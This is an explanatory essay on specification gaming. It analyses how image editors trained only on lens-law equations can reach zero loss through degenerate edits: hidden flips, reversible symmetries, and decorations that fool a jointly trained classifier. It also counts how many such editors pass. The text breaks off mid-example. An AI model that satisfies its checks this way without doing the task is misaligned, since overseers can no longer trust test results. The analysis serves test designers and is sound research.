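# How learners pass formal tests with degenerate edits: flips, hidden symmetries and out-of-distribution decorations

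## What does it mean for a learner to pass its tests without doing the job?

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition appears in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, and they had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the learner for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly hard, the learner flipped it over, which raised its bottom face and collected the reward. A fuller specification would also have required the red block to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top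 of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers easily miss such criteria, which leaves the specification broad enough for a degenerate solution to satisfy it.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the specification is correct but the learner picks up a goal that agrees with it in training and departs from it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The agent learned to do this by following an expert, and it kept following when the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order.

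An image editor is a convenient example of specification gaming because its whole specification fits into four short equations, and we can ask which editors satisfy them. *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor that must change one attribute of a picture, such as the colour of a shape, and leave everything else alone. The intended editor satisfies the equations, but so do some that nobody would want, such as one that recolours the shape and also flips the picture, or one that adds an object to mislead the classifier.

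### From an equation to a loss

A behavioural test is an equation between two computations that should give the same output on every input. At least one of them contains a trainable network. For a classifier, one side is the network's answer and the other is the correct label.

Training needs a number to push down, and the designer makes three choices to get one. The first is a measure of difference, D, which is zero when two outputs agree and positive when they do not; squared pixel difference will do for pictures. Next comes a distribution of inputs, usually the training data, over which to average D. If f and g are the two computations, the loss for the test is

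L(f, g) = E [ D( f(x), g(x) ) ],

where E stands for the average over inputs x drawn from the data. Several tests give several losses of this form, and the remaining choice is a set of positive weights with which to add them up.

No term in that sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. A term is zero only if its equation holds on the data (strictly, on all but a negligible share of it). Fan and colleagues prove versions of both steps as lemmas. The weights therefore matter only while some tests still fail, when they determine how far training will sacrifice one test to another. At zero loss they make no difference. A perfect score also covers only the pictures that the distribution supplies, because the loss is an average over those pictures alone.

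### One coloured shape and four tests

Fan and colleagues tried their tests on computer-generated pictures, 32 pixels by 32, each of one shape on a black background. The shape is an ellipse, a rectangle or a triangle. Its hue is red, green or blue, with slight random variation around each, and its saturation, brightness, width, height and position also vary.

Two learners work on these pictures. The reader, written get, takes a picture d and returns the value of an attribute, here a colour name. The editor, written put, takes a picture d and a requested value a, and returns a new picture put(d, a). The training data for the colour task are pictures with colour labels. They don't include pairs such as a red square and the same square in blue, so the loss never compares an edit with a correct edit. Four equations alone have to express "change the colour and nothing else".

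| Test | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | get(d) = ℓ, where ℓ is the label of d | The reader reports the labelled colour. |
| PutGet | get(put(d, a)) = a | After an edit to colour a, the reader reports a. |
| GetPut | put(d, get(d)) = d | An edit to the colour that the shape already has changes nothing. |
| Undoability | put(put(d, a), get(d)) = d | An edit to colour a, then an edit back to the original colour, restores the original picture. |

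The requested colour a is a random draw from a distribution that the designer chooses. Written out, the objective is

α · E [ D( get(d), ℓ ) ] + β · E [ D( get(put(d, a)), a ) ] + γ · E [ D′( put(d, get(d)), d ) ] + δ · E [ D′( put(put(d, a), get(d)), d ) ],

with D for differences between colours, D′ for differences between pictures, and α, β, γ and δ for the weights. For their colour editor Fan and colleagues gave Undoability ten times the weight of each of the other three.

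Let d be a red square, ten pixels wide, in the upper left corner, and let a be blue. The reader returns "red" for d, which is the label, so Classify holds. Given d and "blue", an editor that works as intended returns a blue square of the same width in the same corner. The reader returns "blue" for this new picture, so PutGet holds. Given d and "red", the editor returns d unchanged, so GetPut holds. Given the blue square and "red", the editor returns a red square of the same width in the same corner. If every pixel matches d, Undoability holds too, and all four terms are zero.

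The condition about every pixel limits which edits are allowed. On the hue scale of these pictures, red covers everything within 8 units of 0, and blue everything within 8 units of 170. Suppose the red square has hue 3. An editor that adds 170 to turn it blue and subtracts 170 to turn it red again recovers the 3. An editor that paints every blue shape in exactly hue 170 can't recover it unless it stores the old hue elsewhere in the picture, because the blue square would look the same whether the original hue was 3 or 5. To be undoable, an edit must therefore keep everything about the original picture that the colour name leaves out. (For a fixed starting colour and a fixed target colour, the edit must be one-to-one.) The equation doesn't specify how the edited picture stores this information.

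### Laws borrowed from databases

PutGet, GetPut and Undoability come from database research. A view is the part of a database that one user sees and edits, such as a list of departments and their managers. When the user changes the view, the system must change the database to match, and generally several changes to the database would produce the requested view. The view-update problem is how to choose among them. In the picture case, the picture is the database and the colour is the view.

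*Update Semantics of Relational Views* (Bancilhon and Spyratos, 1981) puts two conditions on the choice of database update. The changed database must yield the changed view, which is PutGet. If the user's update leaves the view as it was, the database must also stay as it was, which is GetPut. The paper's example of breaking the second condition is a degenerate edit, though the paper doesn't call it that. A user asks to replace one manager with another in a department, which changes nothing in the current view. The system makes the replacement and also adds an employee to every department. The list of managers is still correct because it doesn't include other employees, but the database has changed.

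Bancilhon and Spyratos also held that users must be able to cancel the effect of any update they make, which is the idea behind Undoability. Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, objected that dropping this requirement allows other reasonable ways of translating updates. The extra options may help a database designer, but they are a reason to keep the requirement when the aim is to restrict what a learner can do.

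The current terms come from research on programming languages. In *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007) used the word "lens" for a pair of functions like get and put, and called a lens well behaved if it satisfies GetPut and PutGet. They were building software to synchronise data such as the bookmark files of different web browsers. In *Towards a Complete Picture of Lens Laws*, Nakano (2019) worked out which of eleven such laws imply which others, and noted that only a few papers had looked at Undoability.

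A programmer who writes put by hand knows what it is for and uses these laws to check the result. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program obeys them, so, as Nakano explains, researchers have designed special languages in which every program does. Fan and colleagues instead use the laws to train a network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower its loss. Apart from the data and the network's architecture, only the laws then steer the result. A programmer would not write a function that obeys the laws but does something silly, whereas gradient descent might well arrive at one.

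### Reading the tests like a lawyer

Fan and colleagues call their way of checking a set of tests "legalistic". The designer imagines a "naughty" learner that cares only about reaching zero loss, and looks for a function that would reach it without doing the job. If the designer finds one, they add a test that this function fails and search again. Gradient descent does not deliberately seek out such functions, but nothing in the loss favours the intended function over another that scores the same.

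An editor can pass two of the basic tests, Classify and PutGet, by throwing the picture away and returning a stock blue square whenever the request is "blue", and likewise for the other colours. GetPut rules this out, because an edit from red to red would replace almost any red shape with the stock one. Foster and colleagues give a simpler example of the same fault. Their data item is a string together with a number, get returns the string, and put installs a new string and always resets the number to 0. They call this a side effect, a change to the data that does not show in the view.

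An editor can also pass GetPut by confining its side effects to cases where GetPut does not apply. If the shape already has the requested colour, the editor returns the picture unchanged; otherwise, it returns the stock shape. This passes Classify, PutGet and GetPut. In *Retentive Lenses*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2020) build a similar lens whose source is an integer and a string. Its get returns the integer, and its put installs the new integer and empties the string if the integer has changed. The lens is well behaved by the standard definition, and they describe the loss of the string as "not desired but 'perfectly legal'". They warn that a database maintained by such a lens might erase important data after an update because the data was not in the view.

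Undoability rules this out. Putting 2 into the pair (1, "hello") gives (2, ""), and putting 1 back gives (1, ""), not the original pair. Similarly, replacing a red square with a stock blue one and then changing it back to red does not recover the red square's original position.

A learner can also fail by doing too little. An editor that ignores every request and returns the picture unchanged satisfies GetPut and Undoability, and of the four tests only PutGet rules it out. But PutGet is only as reliable as the reader it uses. Without Classify, a reader might use the names red, green and blue for the left, middle and right thirds of the picture. Paired with an editor that slides the shape from one third to another, it could satisfy the three remaining equations without any colour changing.

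This argument rests on two idealised assumptions. Fan and colleagues treat a neural network as a universal approximator, meaning that for any function with the right kind of input and output, some setting of the parameters computes it. They also assume that training can bring the loss to its minimum, which is zero for these four tests. Every function that satisfies the equations is then a possible outcome, so a single bad one shows that the tests do not determine the behaviour. This is a difficulty for the view the paper investigates, that tasks (its name for equations of this kind) determine what a model does, and it is why the paper looks for further tests.

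Real networks have less freedom than an idealised learner. The colour editor in the experiments turns a picture into 32 numbers, adds a shift that depends only on the requested colour, and turns the result back into a picture, so it cannot compute every function of picture and request. Training may also stop with the loss well above zero, or it may settle on the honest edit even though other edits would score equally well. Finding a loophole by argument proves that the tests permit a bad editor, but doesn't show how often training will produce one. The loophole is probably still worth finding, because Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. In that respect, real learners become more like the idealised one as they improve.

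## How can an image editor pass every test and still flip the picture?

Fan and colleagues found bad editors that satisfy the letter of their tests. One recolours a shape as requested and then flips it vertically. A reader that has only learned to name colours may well ignore position and orientation. If it does, it returns "blue" for a blue triangle whether the triangle points up or down, so the flipped result passes PutGet.

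Fan and colleagues write that this editor also satisfies GetPut, but as described, it doesn't. GetPut requires the image to stay the same when the request is for the colour the shape already has, and an editor that flips after every edit would turn a red triangle upside down when the request is "red". The example works if the editor flips only when the colour changes.

### The repaired editor

Write an item as a pair (colour, orientation), where the orientation is up or down, and leave out everything else about the picture for now. The reader returns the first entry of the pair. The editor follows two rules:

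- If the request matches the current colour, return the item unchanged.
- Otherwise, replace the colour and swap up and down.

Here is what happens to a red triangle that points up.

| Test | Computation | Result the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | get(red, up) = red | red |
| PutGet, request "blue" | put((red, up), blue) = (blue, down); get(blue, down) = blue | blue |
| PutGet, request "red" | put((red, up), red) = (red, up); get(red, up) = red | red |
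| GetPut | put((red, up), red) = (red, up) | (red, up) |
| Undoability, request "blue" | put((red, up), blue) = (blue, down); put((blue, down), red) = (red, up) | (red, up) |
| Undoability, request "red" | put((red, up), red) = (red, up), and the same again | (red, up) |

The same lines hold for any other colours, and for a triangle that starts pointing down. All four losses are zero, yet every real change of colour turns the shape upside down. Flipping the whole picture instead of the shape works the same way, except that a shape near the top also moves to near the bottom.

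### Two flips cancel

Undoability catches side effects that lose information, such as moving every recoloured shape to a stock position. A flip loses no information, and a second flip reverses it. The test compares the original picture with the result of changing the colour from a to b and back. Both edits flip the picture if a and b differ, and neither does if they are the same, so the final picture is always the right way up. When the colours differ, the picture after the first edit is upside down, but the only equation about that picture is PutGet, which concerns its colour.

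Research on lenses contains examples that closely resemble both flip editors. Foster and colleagues describe a lens whose data item is a string with a version number. Its get returns the string, and its put raises the number by one whenever the string changes. This lens satisfies GetPut and PutGet but fails Undoability, because changing the string and then changing it back raises the version number by two. If the number instead alternated between 0 and 1, two changes would restore it. The lens would then pass Undoability too, and it would be the repaired flip editor with a version number in place of an orientation.

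Nakano's example of a lens that satisfies Undoability is a numerical version of the editor that flips every time. The data items and the views are whole numbers, with get(s) = ⌊s/2⌋ and put(s, v) = 2v − s + 1 + 2⌊s/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If we write s as 2q + r, where r is 0 or 1, then get returns q and put returns 2v + 1 − r, so put replaces q with v and changes r to 1 − r. For example, the view of 6 is 3. Putting 5 into 6 gives 11, and putting 3 into 11 gives 6 again, as Undoability requires. But putting 3 straight into 6 gives 7, which breaks GetPut. This lens also satisfies PutGet, so GetPut is not redundant among the four tests.

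The extra change need not be its own inverse, although Fan and colleagues describe the loophole as one of "potentially very many self-inverse symmetries". An editor that turns the picture a quarter turn clockwise at every change of colour fails Undoability, because changing the colour and then changing it back leaves the picture upside down. If the editor instead makes the quarter turn clockwise from red to blue and anticlockwise from blue to red, it passes, because the second turn cancels the first.

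### All the editors that pass

To find every editor that passes, write an item as (a, c), where a is the attribute and c is everything else. For the coloured shapes, c holds the kind of shape, its size, position, saturation and brightness, and also its exact hue within the red, green or blue band. The intended editor replaces a and keeps c:

put((a, c), b) = (b, c).

Fan and colleagues prove that an editor built this way satisfies all four tests. The question is which others do.

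Suppose that the reader is correct, so that get(a, c) = a, and that the edited picture is still an ordinary picture of one coloured shape. PutGet then forces the new colour to be b. The rest of the edited picture may depend on anything that the editor receives, namely a, b and c. Every editor that passes PutGet therefore has the form

put((a, c), b) = (b, g_ab(c)),

where g_ab is whatever the editor does to the rest of the picture when it changes a to b.

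GetPut applies when b equals a. It requires (a, g_aa(c)) = (a, c) for every c, so g_aa must be the identity function.

Undoability requires that editing (a, c) to b and then back to a returns (a, c). The first edit gives (b, g_ab(c)) and the second gives (a, g_ba(g_ab(c))), so g_ba(g_ab(c)) must equal c for every c. The same holds with a and b exchanged, so g_ab and g_ba are inverses.

Those are the only conditions. All four equations hold if the editor applies any reversible change for each pair of different colours, uses its inverse in the opposite direction, and has the identity as g_aa. The change for one pair doesn't constrain the change for another. An editor could therefore flip the picture between red and blue, mirror it left to right between red and green, and work perfectly between green and blue.

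An unseen symmetry is a reversible change that leaves every test result unchanged. If the reader outputs only the colour, any reversible rearrangement of c qualifies, including ones much stranger than a flip. For example, the editor could swap wide shapes with tall ones, or pale shapes with vivid ones.

The argument assumes that the same range of c is available for every attribute value, which isn't true of some attributes. Fan and colleagues give the example of "blue-circleness", a score from 0 to 1 for how much a shape resembles a blue circle. More shapes score 0 than 0.4, so an edit from 0 to 0.4 must lose information, and no reversible g_ab exists. Even an editor that makes no degenerate edits then fails Undoability unless it can store the lost details outside the picture, which the paper's modified version allows.

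### When the extra change is wanted

No g_ab violates the equations. *A clear picture of lens laws*, by Fischer, Hu and Pacheco, gives an example with a pair of numbers, which it compares to the width and height of a picture, and a get that returns the width. One put replaces the width and leaves the height alone. Another replaces the width and multiplies the height by the ratio of the new width to the old. Changing the width of a 10 by 20 picture to 15 gives 15 by 20 with the first put and 15 by 30 with the second.

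Both editors satisfy GetPut and PutGet with the same reader. They also pass Undoability, since the scaling editor's g_ab multiplies the height by b/a and its g_ba multiplies it by a/b. Someone resizing a photograph would want the scaling and see the plain edit as a distortion, while someone who asked to change only the width would see the scaling as a side effect. Which edit is right depends on what the user wanted, and the tests don't measure that.

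By contrast, Fischer and colleagues show that if a put function belongs to any lens that satisfies GetPut and PutGet, only one get function fits it. To see why, suppose that get₁ and get₂ both fit the same put. By GetPut for get₂, any data item s equals put(s, get₂(s)), so get₁(s) = get₁(put(s, get₂(s))). By PutGet for get₁, get₁(put(s, get₂(s))) = get₂(s), so get₁ and get₂ are the same function.

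Training an image editor from colour labels determines the reader but still allows more than one editor. Knowing the correct editor would determine both, but the training data contain no correct edits.

### How many editors pass

Fan and colleagues do not count the editors that pass their tests, but the count below follows in a few lines from the conditions on g_ab.

Let G be a finite set of unseen symmetries that includes "do nothing" and, for each of its members, the inverse. Assume that the extra change depends only on the old and new attribute values, so that the editor picks one member of G for each change of value and applies it to every picture. With k attribute values there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of different values. Each pair allows a free choice from G in one direction, and Undoability then fixes the other direction. The number of editors that pass is

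|G|^(k(k − 1)/2),

where |G| is the number of members of G. If a flip is the only extra change available, G has two members, "do nothing" and "flip".

| Attribute values | Pairs of different values | Editors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours | 1 | 2 |
| 3 colours | 3 | 8 |
| 10 digits | 45 | 2^45, about 35 trillion |

Each row has only one intended editor, the one that makes no extra change for any pair. A flip is a poor example of an unseen symmetry for digits, because a reader needs orientation to tell a 6 from a 9. Reversing the slant of the handwriting is a better example if the reader ignores slant, and the count stays the same.

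Dropping the assumption makes the number larger. The shapes are between 5 and 27 pixels wide, so there are 23 possible whole-pixel widths. An editor might flip shapes of some widths and not others. A flip doesn't change the width, so the second edit would still undo the first. There are 2^23 ways to choose which widths to flip, and so 2^69 editors that pass with three colours.

The count is not a probability, because a network may represent the intended edit far more easily than one that flips shapes of odd width. Fan and colleagues say that in practice training on the basic tests often converges to the desired behaviour. But the settings they list for their colour, digit and face editors all include PutPut, an added test on two edits in a row, so those runs are weak evidence about the four tests alone.

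### The same tests as a scorecard

Researchers also use three of the four tests to grade finished image editors. A counterfactual image shows what a picture would have looked like if one of its causes had been different, and usually there is no true version to compare it with. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed scoring such images on "effectiveness", "composition" and "reversibility", which are PutGet, GetPut and Undoability respectively. Two 2025 papers, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, still measure all three.

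*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the scores can't show which model is best unless one clearly beats the others on all three, because a model that does nothing gets a perfect result on two of them. The flip editor is a harder case, because it ties with the intended editor at a perfect score on every measure, provided that the classifier used for effectiveness ignores orientation. Monteiro and colleagues also repeat the round trip several times to expose gradual damage to a picture, but this doesn't catch the flip editor, because m round trips contain 2m flips, and an even number of flips restores the original picture.

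Monteiro and colleagues cite theorems by which these three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. But an editor with all three may fit a different causal model from the one that produced the pictures. With two colours, for example, the flip editor fits a model in which a hidden coin toss lies behind each picture. Red triangles point up on heads and down on tails, and blue triangles do the opposite. A red triangle that points up must have come from heads, so it would have pointed down if it had been blue, which is what the flip editor returns.

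In the designer's intended model, triangles of both colours point up when the coin lands heads. If the coin is fair, the two models produce the same pictures in the same proportions, so no number of pictures labelled by colour is enough to distinguish them.

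## Does testing two edits in a row rule out the flip?

Undoability looks at two edits in a row only when the second one goes back to the original colour. Fan and colleagues propose a stricter test, PutPut, which covers every pair of edits:

put(put(d, a), b) = put(d, b).

Editing a picture to *a* and then to *b* must give the same picture as editing it straight to *b*. The result may depend on the original picture and the last request, but not on any requests in between.

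If GetPut also holds, Undoability follows in two steps, which Nakano sets out. Let b be the original colour, get(d). Then

put(put(d, a), get(d)) = put(d, get(d)) = d,

where the first equality is PutPut and the second is GetPut. PutPut can't do this by itself. The editor that returns a stock shape for each colour satisfies it, because the second stock shape replaces the first, but still fails Undoability.

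With three colours, PutPut rules out the flip editor from the previous section, which flips the picture whenever the colour changes. Start with a red triangle that points up. An edit to green turns it upside down, and a second edit to blue turns it upright again. A direct edit from red to blue flips it only once, so that blue triangle points down. The two results differ, so the editor fails PutPut. *A Language for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (Greenwald, Moore and colleagues, 2003) uses the string with a version number in the same way. Two changes of the string raise the number by two, but a direct change raises it by one.

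PutPut blocks an editor that flips at every change among three or more colours, but many similar editors still pass. Fan and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that PutPut, together with PutGet and GetPut, blocks the flipping example "and similar modifications of the data get is insensitive to".

### Flips that agree with one another

In the earlier notation, put((a, c), b) = (b, g_ab(c)), where c is everything but the colour and g_ab is the extra change that the editor makes between a and b. Take a third colour z. Editing (a, c) to b and then to z gives (z, g_bz(g_ab(c))), and editing it straight to z gives (z, g_az(c)). PutPut therefore adds one condition, for all a, b, z and c:

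g_bz(g_ab(c)) = g_az(c).

This requires the extra changes to agree with one another. It doesn't require any of them to be "do nothing".

Fan and colleagues do not solve the condition, but the solution is short. Choose one colour as a reference, say red, and let h_a be the extra change that the editor makes from red to a. By GetPut, h_red does nothing. Going from red to a and then to b must match going straight from red to b, so g_ab after h_a equals h_b. Undoing h_a first gives

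g_ab = h_b ∘ h_a⁻¹,

where ∘ means "after". Conversely, any choice of reversible changes h gives an editor that passes, because in g_bz ∘ g_ab = h_z ∘ h_b⁻¹ ∘ h_b ∘ h_a⁻¹ the two middle terms cancel and leave g_az.

For example, let h_green do nothing and let h_blue be the flip. The resulting editor flips a shape whenever it becomes blue or stops being blue, and works perfectly between red and green. These are all the routes through three different colours:

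| Two edits | Flips | Direct edit | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| red → green → blue | 0 + 1 | red → blue | 1 |
| red → blue → green | 1 + 1 | red → green | 0 |
| green → red → blue | 0 + 1 | green → blue | 1 |
| green → blue → red | 1 + 1 | green → red | 0 |
| blue → red → green | 1 + 0 | blue → green | 1 |
| blue → green → red | 1 + 0 | blue → red | 1 |

Two flips cancel, so both sides agree in every row. Routes that repeat a colour also pass, because the other tests already cover them. The editor passes all five tests even though it turns every red or green shape upside down when making it blue.

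Of the eight editors that pass the basic tests with three colours and a flip, PutPut removes four. Three of these flip between just one pair of colours, and the other flips between all three pairs. The four that remain are the intended editor and three that each treat one colour as upside down relative to the other two.

Testing longer sequences of edits would not help. If PutPut holds, each edit makes no difference to the result of the next, so a sequence of any length gives the same result as its last edit alone. An editor that passes PutPut therefore also passes a test with ten edits in a row.

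### How many editors are left

The earlier count of passing editors changes as follows (this is again a consequence of the equations, and Fan and colleagues do not give it). Keep the same assumptions, and suppose that G, the set of unseen symmetries, also contains the result of applying any two of its members in turn. The editor has a free choice of h for each value except the reference, and those choices fix everything else. With k values there are

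|G|^(k − 1)

editors that pass. If G contains only "do nothing" and one flip, the numbers are these:

| Attribute values | Pass the four basic tests | Also pass PutPut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours | 2 | 2 |
| 3 colours | 8 | 4 |
| 10 digits | 2^45, about 35 trillion | 2^9 = 512 |

For ten digits, PutPut rules out nearly all the possible editors, but 511 of the 512 that remain are still wrong. PutPut is useful to a designer who has another way to find the right one, such as anchor pairs (examples of an input with its correct output), because it leaves nine independent choices to settle instead of 45.

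If the flip can again depend on which of the 23 widths a shape has, there are 2^23 choices of h for each colour except the reference. With three colours, 2^46 editors (about 70 trillion) pass, compared with 2^69 under the basic tests.

### With two values, PutPut adds nothing

The first row of the table has the same number in both columns. We can see why by applying the flip editor, with only red and blue available, to a red triangle that points up.

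| Requests | After the first edit | After the second edit | Direct edit to the second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, then red | (red, up) | (red, up) | (red, up) |
| red, then blue | (red, up) | (blue, down) | (blue, down) |
| blue, then red | (blue, down) | (red, up) | (red, up) |
| blue, then blue | (blue, down) | (blue, down) | (blue, down) |

The last two columns agree in every row. Swapping "red" with "blue", or "up" with "down", gives the cases for the other starting pictures, so PutPut holds in every case.

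The same is true of any editor for a two-valued attribute, whatever its side effects. Suppose that it satisfies PutGet, GetPut and Undoability, and consider the possible requests:

- If the first request matches the original value, GetPut says that the first edit changes nothing. Only the second edit matters, as PutPut requires.
- If the first request changes the value and the second repeats it, the picture already has the requested value by PutGet. GetPut then says that the second edit changes nothing.
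- If the first request changes the value and the second changes it again, the second must be for the original value, since there are only two. Undoability says that the two edits restore the original picture, and by GetPut a direct edit to the original value returns that picture too.

These are the only cases, so PutPut can reveal something new only when the original value and the two requests are all different. If all three are drawn evenly and independently from three colours, that happens in 6 of the 27 combinations, or about 22% of the time. With ten digits it happens 72% of the time, and with only two values it never happens.

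Fan and colleagues used PutPut to train their face editor, whose only attribute was whether the person was smiling. Because the training labels had only two values, any editor with zero loss on the other tests also had zero loss on PutPut. The PutPut term may still have affected how training reached a solution.

### Mirror images and arbitrary pairings

The two-value case also undermines a comparison that Fan and colleagues make with CycleGAN, which trains one network to translate pictures from one set to another and a second network to translate them back. CycleGAN mainly checks that a round trip returns the original picture. Fan and colleagues point out that both networks could mirror their pictures left to right and still pass, because the second mirroring would undo the first. They say that PutPut "does not allow this behaviour" and that their tests therefore give more guarantees than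 CycleGAN does.

But to make the comparison, they put the two sets of pictures together and label each picture with the set it came from, which gives an attribute with two values. Suppose an editor returns a picture unchanged if it already belongs to the requested set, and otherwise translates it and mirrors it. If the editor would pass without the mirroring, and the reader gives a picture and its mirror image the same label, then the editor with the mirroring satisfies PutGet, GetPut and Undoability and, by the argument above, PutPut.

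GetPut does rule out an editor that mirrors a picture even when the picture is already in the requested set. But Fan and colleagues note that the original CycleGAN work also has an optional loss for this, which penalizes each network for changing pictures from its own target set. With three or more sets, PutPut would exclude an editor that mirrors a picture every time it moves from one set to another, but would still allow one that mirrors only when a picture enters or leaves one particular set.

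Just after this comparison, Fan and colleagues concede that even their full set of tests doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. In their example, the data items are circle, square, red and green, and the task is to turn shapes into colours and back while changing as little as possible. One editor pairs circle with red and square with green; another pairs circle with green and square with red. Both editors are reversible and pass every test, including PutPut. Nothing in the data makes either pairing the right one, and Fan and colleagues say it is impossible to know which is correct without further restrictions on the remaining attributes.

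They call this a degenerate example. It is extreme because even a person couldn't tell which answer is intended, whereas anyone can see that changing a triangle's colour shouldn't turn it upside down. But the equations don't distinguish between the two cases. An editor has to match a given red triangle to a blue one, and both the upright and the upside-down blue triangle satisfy the equations.

### Something stays constant, but what?

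The editor must choose what database theory calls a complement. A complement of a view is a second view that, together with the first, determines the whole database. *Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (2022) illustrates this with a database that may contain a, b, both or neither. The view shows whether a is present, and the complement shows whether b is present.

Bancilhon and Spyratos showed that any complement can be used to carry out updates, by changing the view as requested and holding the complement constant. At first this seemed to solve the view-update problem, since a designer would only have to define the right complement. But as *Re-looking at the View Update Problem* explains, a view has many complements.

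In the small database, the choice of complement determines what happens to b when a is edited. The complement could record whether a and b match, meaning both are present or both are absent, instead of whether b is present. Combined with the view, this also determines the database. If a is added to an empty database, holding the original complement constant leaves b absent. Holding the new one constant means adding b as well, so that the two still match, and removing a then removes b. If the presence of a stands for colour and the presence of b for orientation, holding the new complement constant gives the flip editor with two colours.

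Lenses that satisfy PutGet, GetPut and PutPut are called "very well behaved". Greenwald and colleagues report that these lenses correspond exactly to the constant-complement updates of Bancilhon and Spyratos, provided that get and put are defined for every possible input. Johnson and Rosebrugh's *Lens put-put laws* (2012) describes such a lens as merely a representation of a constant-complement strategy.

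One half of this result is easy to check with pictures. For any editor that passes, let the complement of a picture d be put(d, red), the editor's own red version of d. Changing d to another colour b leaves the red version unchanged, because put(put(d, b), red) = put(d, red) by PutPut. The red version and the original colour together determine d, because put(put(d, red), get(d)) = d by Undoability. So every editor that passes keeps something constant. For the editor that flips shapes on the way into and out of blue, the constant for an upright blue triangle is an upside-down red one. PutPut only compares the editor's outputs with each other, not with correct edits.

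The right complement can depend on the purpose. In the earlier example of resizing a picture, the plain put keeps the height constant, and the scaling put keeps the ratio of height to width constant. The scaling put passes PutPut because successive scale factors multiply. Changing the width of a 10 by 20 picture to 15 and then to 30 gives 15 by 30 and then 30 by 60, and changing the width directly from 10 to 30 also gives 30 by 60.

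Fan and colleagues define the ideal editor using a complement. An encoder splits the picture into its attribute and a statistically independent complement, the editor replaces the attribute, and a decoder recombines them. But the definition requires only that a suitable complement exists. An encoder could record orientation in the complement correctly for red and green shapes and reverse it for blue ones. If shapes of every colour are equally likely to point up or down, independently of everything else there, this split also meets the definition, and it produces the flip.

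### A test that databases often can't pass

The usual complaint about PutPut among database and lens researchers is that it is too restrictive. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States* notes that researchers on view updating consider it too strong for practical use. Greenwald and colleagues left it out of the requirements for their programming language because one of their most important building blocks doesn't satisfy it.

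Their address book illustrates the difficulty. The full version lists a phone number and a web address for each person, but the view shows only the phone number. When someone adds a new name through the view, the system fills in a default web address. Suppose a user deletes Chris from the view and later adds Chris back with the same number. The deletion removed Chris's web address, so the system fills in the default. A single update to the same final view would have kept the original address, because Chris would still have been in the full version. The two results differ, so PutPut fails, even though the system behaved sensibly.

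Johnson and Rosebrugh propose weaker versions of PutPut that depend on whether an update inserts or deletes information. These allow losses like the one in the address book, and they don't force the lens to hold a complement constant. They wouldn't help exclude the flip, because it loses no information. PutPut forbids losses that a database user might accept, but it allows an image editor to scramble the information it retains in any reversible way.

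Testing two edits in a row may also make training harder. Fan and colleagues report from informal observation that training is more stable with the basic tests. They suggest this is because put appears on both sides of the PutPut equation, so the target moves as the editor learns. In the basic tests the target is fixed: a label, a requested value or the original picture.

PutPut, like GetPut and Undoability, also accepts an editor that does nothing. When Fan and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of film reviews from IMDB, the editor often returned the text unchanged. They think that because this solution fails only PutGet, the penalty was too weak to move training away from it.

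## How can an editor pass by adding something the classifier has never seen?

All the editors counted so far return an ordinary picture of one coloured shape, but the tests don't require that. PutGet constrains only the reader's output for the edited picture, and the reader was trained on pictures of single shapes.

Fan and colleagues describe an editor that exploits this. Given a blue square and the request "red", it leaves the square blue and draws a red circle next to it. No training picture contained two shapes, so the training labels didn't determine what the reader should return here. It might return the colour of the leftmost shape, in which case a circle drawn to the left of the square produces "red" and the edit passes PutGet. Fan and colleagues call this an adversarial decoration, and present it as a possibility to guard against, not as something that happened in their experiments.

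The flip editor at least changes the colour, whereas this editor doesn't do the job at all.

### What a decoration needs

A decorating editor can pass the four basic tests under these conditions:

- The reader returns the requested colour for some pictures in which the original shape doesn't have that colour.
- The editor is able to produce those pictures.
- The editor can recognise its own addition and remove it.

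Classify covers only labelled training pictures, so it doesn't prevent the reader's mistake. A reader can be right about every shape on its own and still give any answer about a pair.

How easily such a mistake arises depends on how the reader is trained. For their handwritten digits, Fan and colleagues trained the reader first and then trained the editor against it, so the editor could only exploit mistakes the reader already made. They trained the colour reader and the colour editor together, and the PutGet loss depends on both. Gradient descent can lower that loss by changing the editor so that the square turns red, or by changing the reader so that it returns "red" for whatever the editor produced. Changing the reader does not raise the Classify loss as long as its answers about single shapes stay the same. Joint training can therefore create the mistake that the editor exploits. A second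 reader, trained separately on the same labels, would not have adapted to the editor in this way, though it might make mistakes of its own.

Whether the editor can produce the right pictures depends partly on space. The widest shape, when fully in view, leaves only five columns of pixels free. An editor could decorate the shapes that leave enough room and properly recolour the rest. Neither operation changes the original shape's size or position, so the editor would make the same choice at the second edit.

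How easily an editor can pass this way also depends on the network's design. In the colour editor, the single shift for "red" would have to draw a red circle beside a blue square but leave a red square alone, which may be hard. A large modern image generator has far fewer limits of this kind.

Only tests with a second edit require the editor to remove its decoration. This is easy with these training data, because any picture with two shapes must have come from the editor. If the data also contained real pictures with two shapes, an editor that treated every left-hand circle as its own decoration would delete some real circles and replace others with its standard one. It would then fail GetPut. To pass, it would need a different mark that real pictures don't contain.

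### The decoration passes PutPut as well

Suppose that the reader names the colour of the leftmost shape, and that the editor follows two rules:

- If the picture contains a decoration, remove it.
- If the request matches the colour of the remaining shape, return the picture as it now is. Otherwise, add a circle of the requested colour to the left of the shape.

Let s be a picture of a blue square, and write "s + red" for the same picture with a red circle added.
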